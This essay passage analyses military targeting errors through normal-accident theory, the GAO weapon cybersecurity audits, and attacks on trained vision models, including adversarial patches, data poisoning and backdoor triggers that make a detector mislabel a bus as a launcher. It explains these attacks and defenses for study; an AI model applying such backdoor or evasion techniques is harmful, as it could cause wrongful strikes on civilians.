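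Even at the same error rate, an army will carry out more wrong strikes if the model allows it to strike more often. Heller himself thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that lower casualties will make it easier for democracies to go to war, though he adds that most weapons developed in the past century had the same effect.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The other version of the "familiar errors" view starts from the whole system around weapons and soldiers, rather than comparing one weapon with another or a weapon with a soldier. It draws on the American sociologist Charles Perrow, whose 1984 book *Normal Accidents* was partly a response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

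Perrow focused on systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means parts affect one another in ways the system's designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. *Tight coupling* means there is little slack between the parts, so a problem in one quickly causes a problem in the next. People have time to work out what is going wrong in a complex system if it has enough slack, and they can plan for the likely failures of a tightly coupled system if it is simple. When a system has both properties, small faults can combine into an accident before anyone understands what is happening.

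Perrow called this a *normal accident*, meaning one that results from the way the system is built and will happen sooner or later, even if rarely. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), normal accidents differ from ordinary component failures because the operators cannot comprehend the events and interactions that lead to them. At Three Mile Island, the operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit how they thought the plant could behave.

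A targeting system could fail in a similar way. Suppose a map update mistakenly places a bus depot inside an area approved for attack. A radio problem delays the drone video that would have shown passengers boarding. The headquarters software marks a target as checked if nobody objects within two minutes. Then a classifier labels one of the buses a missile launcher. Each of these problems would be harmless on most days, but together they lead to a strike on a bus that no one has looked at. A better classifier could have prevented the strike, but so could a correct map, a working radio or a longer wait.

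An investigator who blamed only the classifier for a targeting error would miss other causes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies systems safety, a branch of engineering, to AI. Engineers in that field attribute accidents to a combination of contributing causes rather than a single chain of events, so the remedy may be to redesign the system around a faulty part.

### Normal accidents with weapons

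In a 2016 paper, UNIDIR applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons and judged that at least some would be complex and tightly coupled, or part of larger systems that are. The opacity of trained models adds to the problem. UNIDIR also warned that a definition of autonomous weapons that starts at launch may be too narrow if software becomes closely involved in choosing targets and planning strikes beforehand. Today's AI targeting aids do some of that work.

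War makes these problems worse. A commander who wants to surprise the enemy may prefer radio silence to being able to monitor a weapon and shut it down. Commanders may also not want their weapons to be too predictable, since the enemy could exploit that. The enemy will also jam radios and look for ways to confuse sensors, whereas nobody is normally trying to make a nuclear plant's safety systems fail.

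Adding safeguards does not always help. A backup is another part that can interact with the rest of the system in unexpected ways, and people may take more risks because they trust it. UNIDIR applies this point to the human operator, who can be a poor backup for a machine whose behavior is hard to observe.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) explains that normal accidents are "not unique to automation", but that automation can tighten the coupling between a system's parts and speed up events until people have no time to step in. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, applies Perrow's theory of such accidents to AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarizes his reasons for expecting them: AI systems are complex, opaque and fast, their designers have other goals besides safety, and developers are racing one another. Perrow's theory already covers complexity and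 speed, and competing goals are common in large organizations. One can therefore expect AI to make accidents more frequent and more severe and still deny that it creates a new kind.

People on the other side also use the same theory. Scharre's report has two chapters on normal accidents, and UNIDIR concluded that autonomous weapons may pose "novel" hazards. They largely agree with the systems view about how accidents happen, but disagree about whether a large enough increase in complexity and speed amounts to a difference in kind.

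Some commentators blamed people, not AI, for the 2026 strike on the school in Minab. Much of the early coverage asked whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was to blame. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, argues that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and that human choices over many years led to the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign also blamed humans. If these accounts are right, the strike shows how deadly the older kinds of error still are, but it is poor evidence about model errors because none caused it.

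### Could the systems view be wrong?

An investigator can find several contributing causes for almost any accident and call the system complex. A theory that fits every accident equally well explains little, so it matters whether any evidence could count against this one.

According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow concluded that the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl meltdown involved serious failures of management and were not inevitable consequences of the technology. But UNIDIR uses Chernobyl and the two lost space shuttles to support its claim that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. If people can classify the same disaster either way after it happens, the disaster does little to test that claim. The claim is also hard to test because it sets no time limit. Someone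 who believes an accident is inevitable can always attribute a system's 20 safe years to luck.

*High-reliability theory*, a rival to normal-accident theory, holds that organizations can run dangerous technology very safely if they design and manage the work well. Its supporters point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have fewer accidents than expected. They think backups make a system safer, while normal-accident theorists think backups often cause accidents. Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organization. UNIDIR doubts that this can succeed with weapons that operate largely outside human oversight. Researchers could test the two theories by rating the complexity and coupling of many systems in advance and then counting their accidents.

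A narrower test would suit targeting better. If wrong strikes come mainly from the system as a whole, a more accurate model should reduce them only a little in a headquarters with an outdated database and two minutes for each decision. Better data and more time should reduce them even if the model stays the same. An army could compare units that use the same model under different procedures, and the same units before and after a model update. If wrong strikes fell whenever the model's error rate fell, whatever the procedures, the model would be the main cause and the systems view would be wrong about those strikes.

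## How conventional weapon systems can be hacked: the US audit of 2018 and what followed

Whether AI makes weapons harder to understand depends on how well armed forces understood the software in their weapons before AI. The fullest public account is probably GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Between 2012 and 2017, military test teams tried to break into American weapons still in development. In nearly all of them, the teams found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities, meaning ones that could keep a weapon from doing its job. The audit covers conventional software, passwords and networks, not trained models.

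### How an attacker gets into a weapon

Nearly everything a modern weapon does depends on software. GAO's list of functions that an attacker might compromise includes targeting a missile, maintaining a pilot's oxygen and flying an aircraft.

An attacker can try any point where information enters a weapon, not only an internet connection. Radio and radar receivers take in signals from outside, and a USB stick can carry a malicious file into a system with no network connection. Weapons also share networks with less protected systems, such as those for logistics and personnel. An attacker who broadcasts a false satellite navigation signal can mislead a weapon without breaking into its computers. Several program officials nonetheless thought weapons were safer than other computer systems because most have no direct connection to the internet.

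GAO divides an attack into three stages: discover, implement and exploit. The attacker first studies the system for weaknesses. Some are unknown even to the owner, but others are public, because software companies announce their security updates, and attackers can learn from each announcement what is wrong with every copy that lacks the update. The attacker then gets in by the easiest route and extends this access to other parts of the system. Once in control, the attacker may wait for a good moment to do any damage.

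Researchers showed how this works on a Jeep Cherokee in 2015. They got in remotely through an internet-connected component, then reached the internal network that links the car's main controls. From there they could shut off the engine and control the brakes.

A similar attack could send a missile into a bus depot. Suppose an intruder gets into a contractor's computer that exchanges files with a military headquarters. The headquarters' planning software does not encrypt its internal messages, so the intruder can read an administrator's password. The intruder uses it to open the target list and replace a rocket launcher's coordinates with the depot's. The missile later hits the depot without malfunctioning. This case is made up, but test teams did find a weapon system that sent passwords unencrypted, and several teams were able to change a system's data.

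Security engineers distinguish three kinds of harm, depending on whether an attacker reads data, changes it or makes a system unavailable. The last column of the table applies these categories to targeting and does not come from the audit.

| What the attacker does | What test teams managed to do | How it could affect a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | Watched operators' screens in real time; downloaded 100 gigabytes | The enemy learns what US forces plan to hit and puts a decoy in its place |
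| Changes data | Changed or deleted data in several systems | The missile flies to the wrong coordinates |
| Makes the system unavailable | Rebooted a system so that it briefly could not do its job | The strike fails, or goes ahead without the video that would have shown the bus |

An intruder can cause a targeting error most directly by changing data. A flaw that crashes a weapon on the launch pad is also mission-critical, but it does not make the weapon hit the wrong target. The audit does not report how many of the flaws would have let an intruder change a target, so its main finding covers a broader problem than wrong strikes.

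### What the test teams did

The auditors read the reports of the military's test teams and interviewed officials, including those at nine weapons programs, but did no hacking themselves. They picked the nine to cover every service and several kinds of weapon, so GAO says the interviews cannot be generalized to all programs. The finding about nearly all weapons is based on the test reports, and the Pentagon's test office had said much the same in its 2017 annual report. But GAO does not say how many test reports the audit covers, so outsiders cannot turn "nearly all" into a percentage.

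The audit sorts its examples by what a defender has to do: protect the system, detect an intruder, respond and recover.

Protection often failed quickly. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals, and a third made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. The teams mostly used simple tools. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. One test had to stop because of safety concerns after the testers only scanned the system, a step that needs little skill. Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers, though not insiders or people with physical access, such as a visitor touring a ship.

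One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official objected that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months or years on a weapon. Whether a password takes a few hours or a few days to guess would then make no real difference. GAO kept the example to show how easily the team got in. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the weapon was secure, since it implies that a password that took three days to guess would have been little better.

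Officials in some programs already knew about the flaws. One program had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier test, and the next test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials said they had worked out a solution, and they blamed contractor error for the failure to put it in place.

Programs can also have better reasons to delay a fix. A faulty update to a missile could be catastrophic, so engineers have to test updates first. Officials at one program said they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days of release, but fully testing one could take months. Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular places. Armed forces may therefore use a weapon for a long time knowing it has a flaw.

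Operators often failed to detect the intruders. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without being noticed, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". In one system the alarm correctly identified the intrusion, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. When a team rebooted another system, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system logged the intruders' activity, but nobody had read the logs.

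The operators ignored a correct red alarm, which is the opposite mistake to automation bias. In both cases people have stopped checking the machine's output, and no AI was involved in the operators' case.

When operators did not notice an attack, the testers told them about it to see how they would respond. One group had noticed the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block. Another needed outside help to get its system working again. In a war, a commander whose system had been hacked would have to decide whether to trust a target list that the intruder might have changed.

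### Why the known flaws were only some of them

GAO concluded that the vulnerabilities the Pentagon knew about were probably a fraction of the total. Test teams had not examined some weapons at all. Some of these were too early in development to test, others had entered service before the Pentagon put much emphasis on such tests, and in some cases officials feared that testing would interfere with operations.

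Most of the tests that did take place lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. With so little time, a team looks for the easiest way in rather than listing them all. The teams generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. They usually left out industrial control systems, which on a ship may run the engines and fire suppression. In one case they could not attack a contractor's network that the weapon used, and in others they had to simulate the weapon's connections to outside systems.

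The audit does not estimate how many flaws the tests missed, but one simple way to try is to compare the results of two separate tests. Suppose two teams test the same weapon and each finds ten flaws, two of which are on both lists. The second team has found a fifth of the first team's flaws. If it has also found about a fifth of all the flaws, the weapon has around 50, of which the two teams together have found 18. This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Real teams look for the easy ones first, which makes their lists overlap more, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate.

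Secrecy makes it harder to learn from known flaws. The Pentagon usually classifies vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as top secret or higher, and officials who assessed vulnerabilities across many weapons were not allowed to tell other programs about specific ones. Experts told GAO that the same flawed design can therefore reappear in a new weapon.

Many weapons also run the same commercial software and so share its flaws. This makes common-cause failure possible even in weapons that don't use a trained model. Such failures may be even worse when an attacker causes them, because someone who has gained access to many weapons can trigger the flaw in all of them on the first day of a war.

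### Confidence without test results

Many program officials, including some whose systems nobody had tested, told GAO that their systems were secure. They pointed to the security controls they had installed, but an installed control may not work. For example, the system with the unencrypted passwords restricted each user to the functions needed for their job. An ordinary user could get around the restriction by reading an administrator's password and logging in with it.

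Some officials whose weapons had been tested said the tests were unrealistic. They argued that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have, and had even asked for details of the weapon's design. Test organizations and National Security Agency officials rejected this argument. They said that a real enemy isn't limited to a few weeks or a small budget, as testers are, and that giving testers inside information partly makes up for those limits.

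The officials have a point, because a test with inside help can show that a flaw exists and what an intruder could do with it, but not how likely a particular enemy is to find it. But that is little reassurance when the testers got in with a default password that anyone could look up.

The audit provides limited evidence about targeting errors. It names no weapon, and each example comes from a single system. The tests took place late in development, when programs could still fix what the testers found, so some of the flaws may never have reached the battlefield. The audit shows that people could have taken control of many weapons, but it reports no strike on a wrong target and does not show that anyone used such control to redirect an attack. Much of the evidence about trained models likewise shows possible failures rather than ones that have occurred.

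GAO had reported as early as 1996 that attackers had seized control of entire defense systems, many of which supported critical functions such as weapons. Yet until about 2014 the Pentagon paid little attention to cybersecurity when it bought weapons. Test agencies recalled that program offices tried to avoid cyber tests in those years, arguing that their weapons had no cybersecurity requirements. GAO's auditors concluded in 2018 that the Pentagon probably had an entire generation of systems whose designers had not adequately considered cybersecurity.

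### What has changed since 2018

GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), covers five programs, which Defense Daily lists as a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. These programs had done or planned more cyber tests during development than earlier ones. But three of the five contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, despite the warning in its own guidance that "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." According to HSToday, contractors said that requests for proposals often required only that they "be cyber resilient", which is too vague to guide a design.

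The follow-up cannot show whether the newer weapons were harder to break into. The auditors did not examine testing in depth, and they left out classified records because of the pandemic. But GAO cites a 2019 report in which the Pentagon's test office said the department was still fielding systems without adequate cybersecurity. This partly answers the objection that programs could fix the flaws before a weapon entered service, because evidently they did not always do so.

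GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps write guidance on putting cybersecurity requirements into contracts. The Army did so in 2022. Navy officials told GAO in May 2026 that they expected to finish theirs, and to make sure the Marine Corps had its own, by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

More recent test results come from the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The office also pays for "red teams", friendly hackers who play the enemy during military exercises. These exercises involve forces and networks already in use, so they cover some of what the 2018 audit left out. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal 2023, says that most of the commands it assessed had effective defenses at the edge of their networks, but that red teams generally succeeded once they got past those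 defenses.

In the same year, relatively simple attacks that sent malicious data into systems by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. The office had also gathered two years of data on possible attacks on combat identification transponders, the devices that help forces tell friends from enemies. It developed ways to reproduce the effects of such attacks safely in aircraft flying in exercises. A real attack might also cause a targeting error. If a friendly aircraft's transponder stopped answering correctly, a missile crew might take the aircraft for an enemy and shoot it down, even though nobody had hacked the crew's own computers.

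The latest results are somewhat better. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes more than 70 cyber assessment events and says that red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Of 12 systems the office assessed, it judged that six could survive the threats they would face in combat, two could in part and four could not, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. In the previous nine years it had judged 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent.

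The rise from 30 to 50 percent is weak evidence of progress. If each system still had a 30 percent chance of passing, there would be about a one in eight chance that six or more out of 12 would pass. The systems also differ from year to year, and survivability covers physical attacks as well as cyberattacks.

Some of the old limits on testing remain. DOT&E still lists networks and subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to attack. It says the military needs more trained red teams, but cuts have reduced the testing workforce. It also sent teams on nine missions to see whether an intruder could physically get into secure facilities. Several sites had weaknesses that would have allowed a cyberattack to follow.

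Two programs in the report directly concern targeting: the Joint Fires Network and the Tomahawk cruise missile. The network is meant to help forces coordinate their strikes. DOT&E assessed it six times and found potential vulnerabilities early enough for developers to start correcting them. DOT&E has also assessed the cybersecurity of upgrades to the Tomahawk's planning and control systems, but the results are classified, and there were no cyber data yet on two newer variants of the missile. The public therefore cannot tell from the report how easily an intruder could change a Tomahawk's target.

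The office is also concerned that, as more military tasks move to cloud computing, several missions will share the same infrastructure and its risks. A single intrusion could then affect many users, just as a flaw in a widely used AI model might.

Meanwhile, AI is making conventional hacking easier. In September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defense command, said the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026). He said defenders used to concentrate on the most serious vulnerabilities, but attackers can now use AI to combine several that seem insignificant. He also said the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, which attackers can use before the defender knows about them, had grown tenfold.

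Attackers were already combining minor flaws before 2018. Stanton was talking about networks, but weapons connect to those networks. If he is right, AI increases the risk of a targeting error even in a weapon that contains no AI, by helping an intruder reach the target list.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Holland Michel called the failures of autonomous systems unique partly because nobody can foresee them. Similarly, after a 41-hour test, the owners of the weapons in the 2018 audit could be fairly sure that more flaws remained, but they did not know where. Incomplete tests and misplaced confidence were therefore common before armed forces used trained models to find targets.

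Conventional flaws may be easier to foresee than model errors when people test for both equally carefully. The tests in the audit were short and narrow, and many of the flaws they found had well-known remedies, such as changing a default password, encrypting messages or installing an update. A competent engineer with enough time would have known to look for them. The audit thus shows how little the Pentagon knew about its weapons, but not how much it could have learned from better testing. Similarly, if a military barely tests a classifier it buys, its surprise at the classifier's mistakes is weak evidence that model errors are inherently hard to foresee.

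Several people can share the blame for a hacked weapon, as they can for an AI targeting error. If an enemy had redirected a missile through one of the 19 flaws that the program left uncorrected, the enemy would have been to blame for the attack. But investigators would also have had to consider the contractor who did not install the fix, the officials who did not check, and whoever let the weapon enter service. They would at least have had a written list of the flaws that these people had failed to fix.

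## Whether fooling a trained model differs from hacking a weapon

An enemy may be able to make a missile hit a bus depot by breaking into a computer, misleading the sensors that supply the target data, or exploiting the trained model that interprets those data. Only the last requires the other side to be using AI, so it is the obvious place to look for a difference in kind.

### How each attack works

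*Intrusion* changes what software does or the data it holds, such as when someone replaces a launcher's coordinates with the depot's. The intruder makes the system break one of its own rules, such as that only authorized planners may edit the target list.

*Sensor deception* changes what reaches the sensor without altering the software. An inflatable launcher with a heater inside has roughly the shape of a real launcher on camera and the warmth of one on an infrared sensor. Camouflage makes a real launcher look like its surroundings.

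Someone can mislead a satellite navigation receiver by broadcasting imitation signals with slightly wrong timing. The receiver uses the time each satellite's signal takes to arrive to calculate its distance from that satellite. Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a millionth of a second, so small timing errors can shift the receiver's calculated position by hundreds of meters. A missile that steers by that receiver may miss by a similar distance, even though all its parts work.

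A strike on an inflatable launcher often wastes only a missile, but if the decoy stands next to a bus depot, the strike may also kill passengers.

Attackers can exploit a trained model in two main ways. They can show it an adversarial input while it is in use, or they can corrupt the examples that developers train it on, which is called *data poisoning*.

Poisoning can create a *backdoor*. The attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels, so the model learns to connect the trigger with the new label. *DETOUR* (2026) explains that a detector attacked this way behaves normally on clean images and misidentifies objects when the trigger appears. A detector that passed every test on ordinary pictures of buses might label a bus as a launcher if the trigger were painted on its roof. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer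 Vision Domain* (2025), backdoors can also make objects disappear from a detector's output.

Attackers can poison data without access to a military network, because developers often start from public image collections and models that others have trained. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) says that this practice is spreading to military applications, where building everything from scratch is very slow and sometimes impossible.

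### Why small changes can fool a model

In the standard definition, an adversarial input is an ordinary input plus a small change chosen to alter the model's answer. Suppose a model labels an image *x* correctly. The attacker looks for a change *d*, no larger than some limit, that makes the model label *x + d* differently. The limit is meant to ensure that a person would still see the same object.

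The altered image of a school bus that a network classified as an ostrich fits this definition. That result and the one with the turtle, both from the 2010s, showed that the effect exists, but they are poor evidence of how well it works against current systems.

One explanation for the effect is that many tiny changes add up. An image of 320 by 320 pixels in three colors consists of 307,200 brightness values, each between 0 and 255. Suppose a simple model multiplies each value by either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and labels the image "launcher" if the total is high enough. If an attacker changes every value by one step in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 307, yet nobody would notice the change to the image. If the direction of each step were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about half a point.

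Real networks are far more complicated than this, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the method to work. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each value. The example also suggests that ordinary tests miss the problem because dust and camera noise are more like the random changes, which very rarely add up in the wrong direction.

Another explanation is that models use clues that people ignore. If launchers in the training pictures tended to have a certain fine texture, the model may rely on it. An attacker can then change the texture without changing anything a person would look at.

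Under both explanations, an adversarial input causes a model error, because no part has failed and no intruder has entered the system. Poisoning is closer to sabotage, because someone interfered with the model before it was finished.

Outdoors, an attacker cannot adjust every pixel a camera records, so researchers have tried changing the lighting. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which an inexpensive projector altered the light on a stop sign so slightly that people could hardly see it, but an AI system classified the sign as a 30-mph speed limit. A more common method is a printed *adversarial patch*, which covers a small area with a striking pattern. Patches fit the standard definition only loosely, because a person can easily see them.

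### Two experiments with vehicles

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) studied patches that hide cars from an overhead camera. They further trained YOLOv3, a 2018 detector, on aerial photographs of cars, and assumed the attacker knows everything about the detector. A computer repeatedly adjusted each patch's pattern to lower the detector's confidence that a car was there, while favoring colors a printer can reproduce.

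One patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 meters, covered much of the car's roof. Another design used three long strips on the ground around the car. Woo and Lee first pasted these patterns into digital images. The detector scored 56 percent on a standard measure of accuracy without any patch, 6 percent with the roof patch and 7 percent with the ground strips.

However, a random pattern on the roof also reduced the score, to 20 percent. By this measure, covering the roof accounted for more than two-thirds of the optimized patch's effect, and people have long covered vehicles to hide them. Optimizing the patch made a larger difference to the detector's confidence, which fell by 73 percent with the optimized roof patch and by only 29 percent with the random one.

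In the outdoor tests, cameras filmed three cars from a height of 40 meters beside a street and from a drone 60 meters above a car park. In the street, the roof patch lowered the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. In the car park, confidence fell to between 21 and 75 percent, depending on the car and the light. The ground strips had reduced confidence most in the digital images, to about 14 percent of normal, but in the street they reduced it to 43 percent in one case and 75 percent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work only if they lie in the right place relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. They credit the outdoor results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so those measurements may be several years older than the digital ones.

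These patches hide vehicles and do not make one object look like another, so they would mostly help an enemy's launchers survive. They could indirectly contribute to a wrong strike, for example if software that counts civilian cars near a target missed some.

The experiment by Liezenga and colleagues, who work at the Dutch research organization TNO, is closer to the case of the bus. They collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They then added a small colorful patch to some of the training pictures and labeled the objects in those pictures as military trucks. If the attack worked, a model trained on this collection would call anything a military truck when the patch was in the picture. These are the results for YOLOv10, the newer of the two detectors they tested:

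| Share of training pictures poisoned | Highest success rate of the attack | Score on clean pictures (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95 |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 88–92 |
| 30 percent | 39 percent | 80–86 |
| 40 percent | 50 percent | 65–77 |

The attack on the older detector succeeded 52 percent of the time when 40 percent of the training pictures were poisoned. But an attacker would struggle to alter so much of a collection, and developers would probably notice that the finished model did badly on clean pictures. The poisoned models also labeled objects as military trucks when no patch was present, often at least as frequently as when there was one. Much of the apparent success may therefore come from the models having learned many wrong labels rather than from a working trigger.

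This attack worked better in earlier research on larger civilian collections, succeeding up to 76 percent of the time when 30 percent of the pictures were poisoned. The military collection is small, so it is unclear which result is the better guide to a real system. Liezenga and colleagues also pasted the patches into pictures digitally, so the success rates do not show how well a printed patch on a real vehicle would work.

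The evidence that conventional weapons can be hacked is stronger than the evidence that military models can be fooled. The testers in the 2018 audit got into actual American weapons, whereas these researchers attacked publicly available detectors that stood in for military ones. Armed forces may have better, unpublished evidence about their own models.

### What an investigator would find

The attacks also differ in what they leave behind. The table treats adversarial inputs and data poisoning separately, because they need different access.

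| Attack | Access needed | What is broken | What a log would show | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | A way into the computer or a connected network | A rule that the system should enforce | Perhaps an odd login or an edited file | Correct the code or settings on every copy |
| Sensor deception | A position in the sensor's view or radio range | Nothing | Normal operation, perhaps with two sensors disagreeing | Add other sensors and teach crews about known decoys |
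| Adversarial input | A position in the sensor's view, and usually a copy of the model or a similar one | No part or line of code | Normal operation, perhaps with a strange pattern in a saved image | Retrain the model on such inputs or screen for them, with no guarantee |
| Data poisoning | A way to alter the training data | The training data, and so the model | Normal operation, with the evidence in the training files | Remove the altered examples and retrain |

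If an intruder edits a target list, the log may show that an unfamiliar account made the change, unless the intruder erased the entry. An adversarial input leaves the same record as an accidental model error, showing that the model received an image and gave an answer. An investigator may be unable to tell the attack from an accident unless the system saved the image.

A program that explains the model's answers may not help either. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The system still recognized the truck, but its explanation program attributed the answer entirely to the cloudy sky in the background.

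Liezenga and colleagues built a program to detect adversarial patches. It learns to reproduce ordinary pictures and flags those it reproduces badly, since a patch rarely resembles anything in an ordinary scene. Given a clean military picture and a patched one, it would rate the patched one as more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. Woo and Lee suggest checking whether detections stay consistent from one video frame to the next. Such defenses make attacks harder, but an attacker who knows about them can look for a pattern that gets past them.

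### Nobody can fully specify what a school looks like

The strongest argument that attacks on models are new is that there are no software patches for adversarial inputs or poisoning. Amoroso and colleagues write that this is because these attacks exploit weaknesses inherent in deep learning. Their argument reflects a difference in what counts as a flaw.

An ordinary software flaw is a departure from a *specification*, a statement of what the program should do. If the specification requires that only authorized planners can edit the target list and somebody else edits it, the program is wrong. A programmer can look for the faulty lines, correct them and check that the rule now holds. For some rules, the programmer can even prove mathematically that the program will never break them.

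A classifier should label a picture "school" if it shows a school, and not otherwise. Nobody knows how to write that requirement as a complete rule about brightness values. Schools can be large or small, new or half ruined, and some look exactly like offices from above, so developers use labeled examples instead. They can count the model's mistakes on test pictures, but without a complete rule they cannot prove that the model is right about all the others.

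Recent progress in proving things about ordinary software sharpens the contrast. Such proofs used to be rare. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes a helicopter whose flight control software DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built with mathematical methods. DARPA invited expert hackers to take control of the helicopter, and they repeatedly failed. But such work has historically taken experts years, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains.

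In that project, run by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, the AI model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by feeding them many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into mathematical statements. Claude then wrote proofs that the test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, and a separate program checked every proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that the proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

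Claude also found and corrected hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In one part of the project, Claude proved not only that the Linux code for a common compression format doesn't crash, but also that it follows the format's published standard. Google DeepMind has proved a similarly strong result for the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. That proof covers the finished program as well as the source code that programmers wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

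Each proof still covers only the properties in its specification. The proofs for the 123 libraries assume a particular type of processor and a simplified model of Linux, and they do not rule out other kinds of bugs. A targeting program could run without crashing and still send a missile to the wrong place. Even a proof that only authorized accounts can edit the target list would not stop an intruder who had stolen a planner's password.

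Engineers could in principle use the same methods to prove that the program running a classifier never crashes and does all its arithmetic correctly. The classifier might still call the bus a launcher, because correct arithmetic on the learned settings produces that answer.

### Two weaknesses in the argument

Ordinary programs often lack a complete specification too. Someone has to write down how a program should behave before anyone can verify it, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, and designers cannot anticipate everything people will do with it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that suggests how much a missing specification matters. Researchers asked Claude to rediscover 21 known bugs that broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. When Claude had to work out the rules from the code,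 it found eight of the bugs by writing informal proofs and 11 by reviewing the code. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found all 21 by writing informal proofs and 20 by reviewing the code.

Even in ordinary software, much of the difficulty is knowing what the rule is, so the contrast with trained models is smaller than it first appears. A difference remains, because the researchers wrote a rule for each of the 21 bugs, while nobody could give Claude a complete rule for recognizing a school.

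Models can also have partial specifications. Engineers can require that if a model labels a picture "school", no patch below a certain size may change the label. Researchers have developed defenses that mathematically guarantee this sort of stability. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the original label was correct, so if the model had labeled the school "barracks", a small patch couldn't change that label either.

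The other weakness is that a fixable flaw is still dangerous until someone fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an outside analysis of Project Glasswing, in which security researchers use Anthropic's models to find software vulnerabilities. After seven months, only 217 of the 5,276 validated vulnerabilities in the project's public register, about 4 percent, had a public fix. Many were recent additions, so the share may rise. Armed forces can be slow as well, as with the weapons program that had corrected one of 20 known flaws before its next test. In a war that lasts a few months, a flaw with a known fix may do as much harm as one without.

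### Decoys exploited the same gap

People who think these attacks are familiar can accept the argument about specifications and still deny that it shows anything new about war, because a human lookout has no complete specification of a school or a launcher either. Inflatable launchers work because an object can look like a launcher to a human or a machine without being one.

Older weapons can also be fooled by things that would not fool a person. Aircraft drop burning flares to draw away heat-seeking missiles. A flare looks nothing like an airplane to a person, but a simple seeker only measures heat. Armies have also captured enemy missiles and tested countermeasures on them, much as an attacker with a copy of a model can test patches designed to fool it.

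This reply works well if the classifier replaces a lookout, because the army never had a specification for the lookout. It works less well if the classifier replaces a list of coordinates, because engineers can write down and check the rule that a missile follows to reach fixed coordinates. If the missile uses a trained model to choose what it hits, they can no longer do that for part of its behavior. Homing missiles made that change long before modern AI, but their designers could describe fairly completely what a simple heat seeker responds to, which nobody can yet do for a large trained model.

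Finding a weakness has also become easier. Someone designing an inflatable launcher has to guess what will convince an observer, while someone with a copy of a model can have a computer try thousands of patterns, measure the effect of each and keep the best. The result will probably work against every other copy of the model. The street and car park tests suggest that some of this advantage is lost outdoors, though how much probably depends on the model and the patch.

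Backdoors in trained models serve the same purpose as older software sabotage, but they are harder to find by inspection. A dishonest programmer can hide an instruction in ordinary software that makes it fail on a certain date, and someone who reads the code carefully may find it. In a trained model, the effect of the trigger is spread over a very large number of numerical settings, and an inspector learns very little from reading them.

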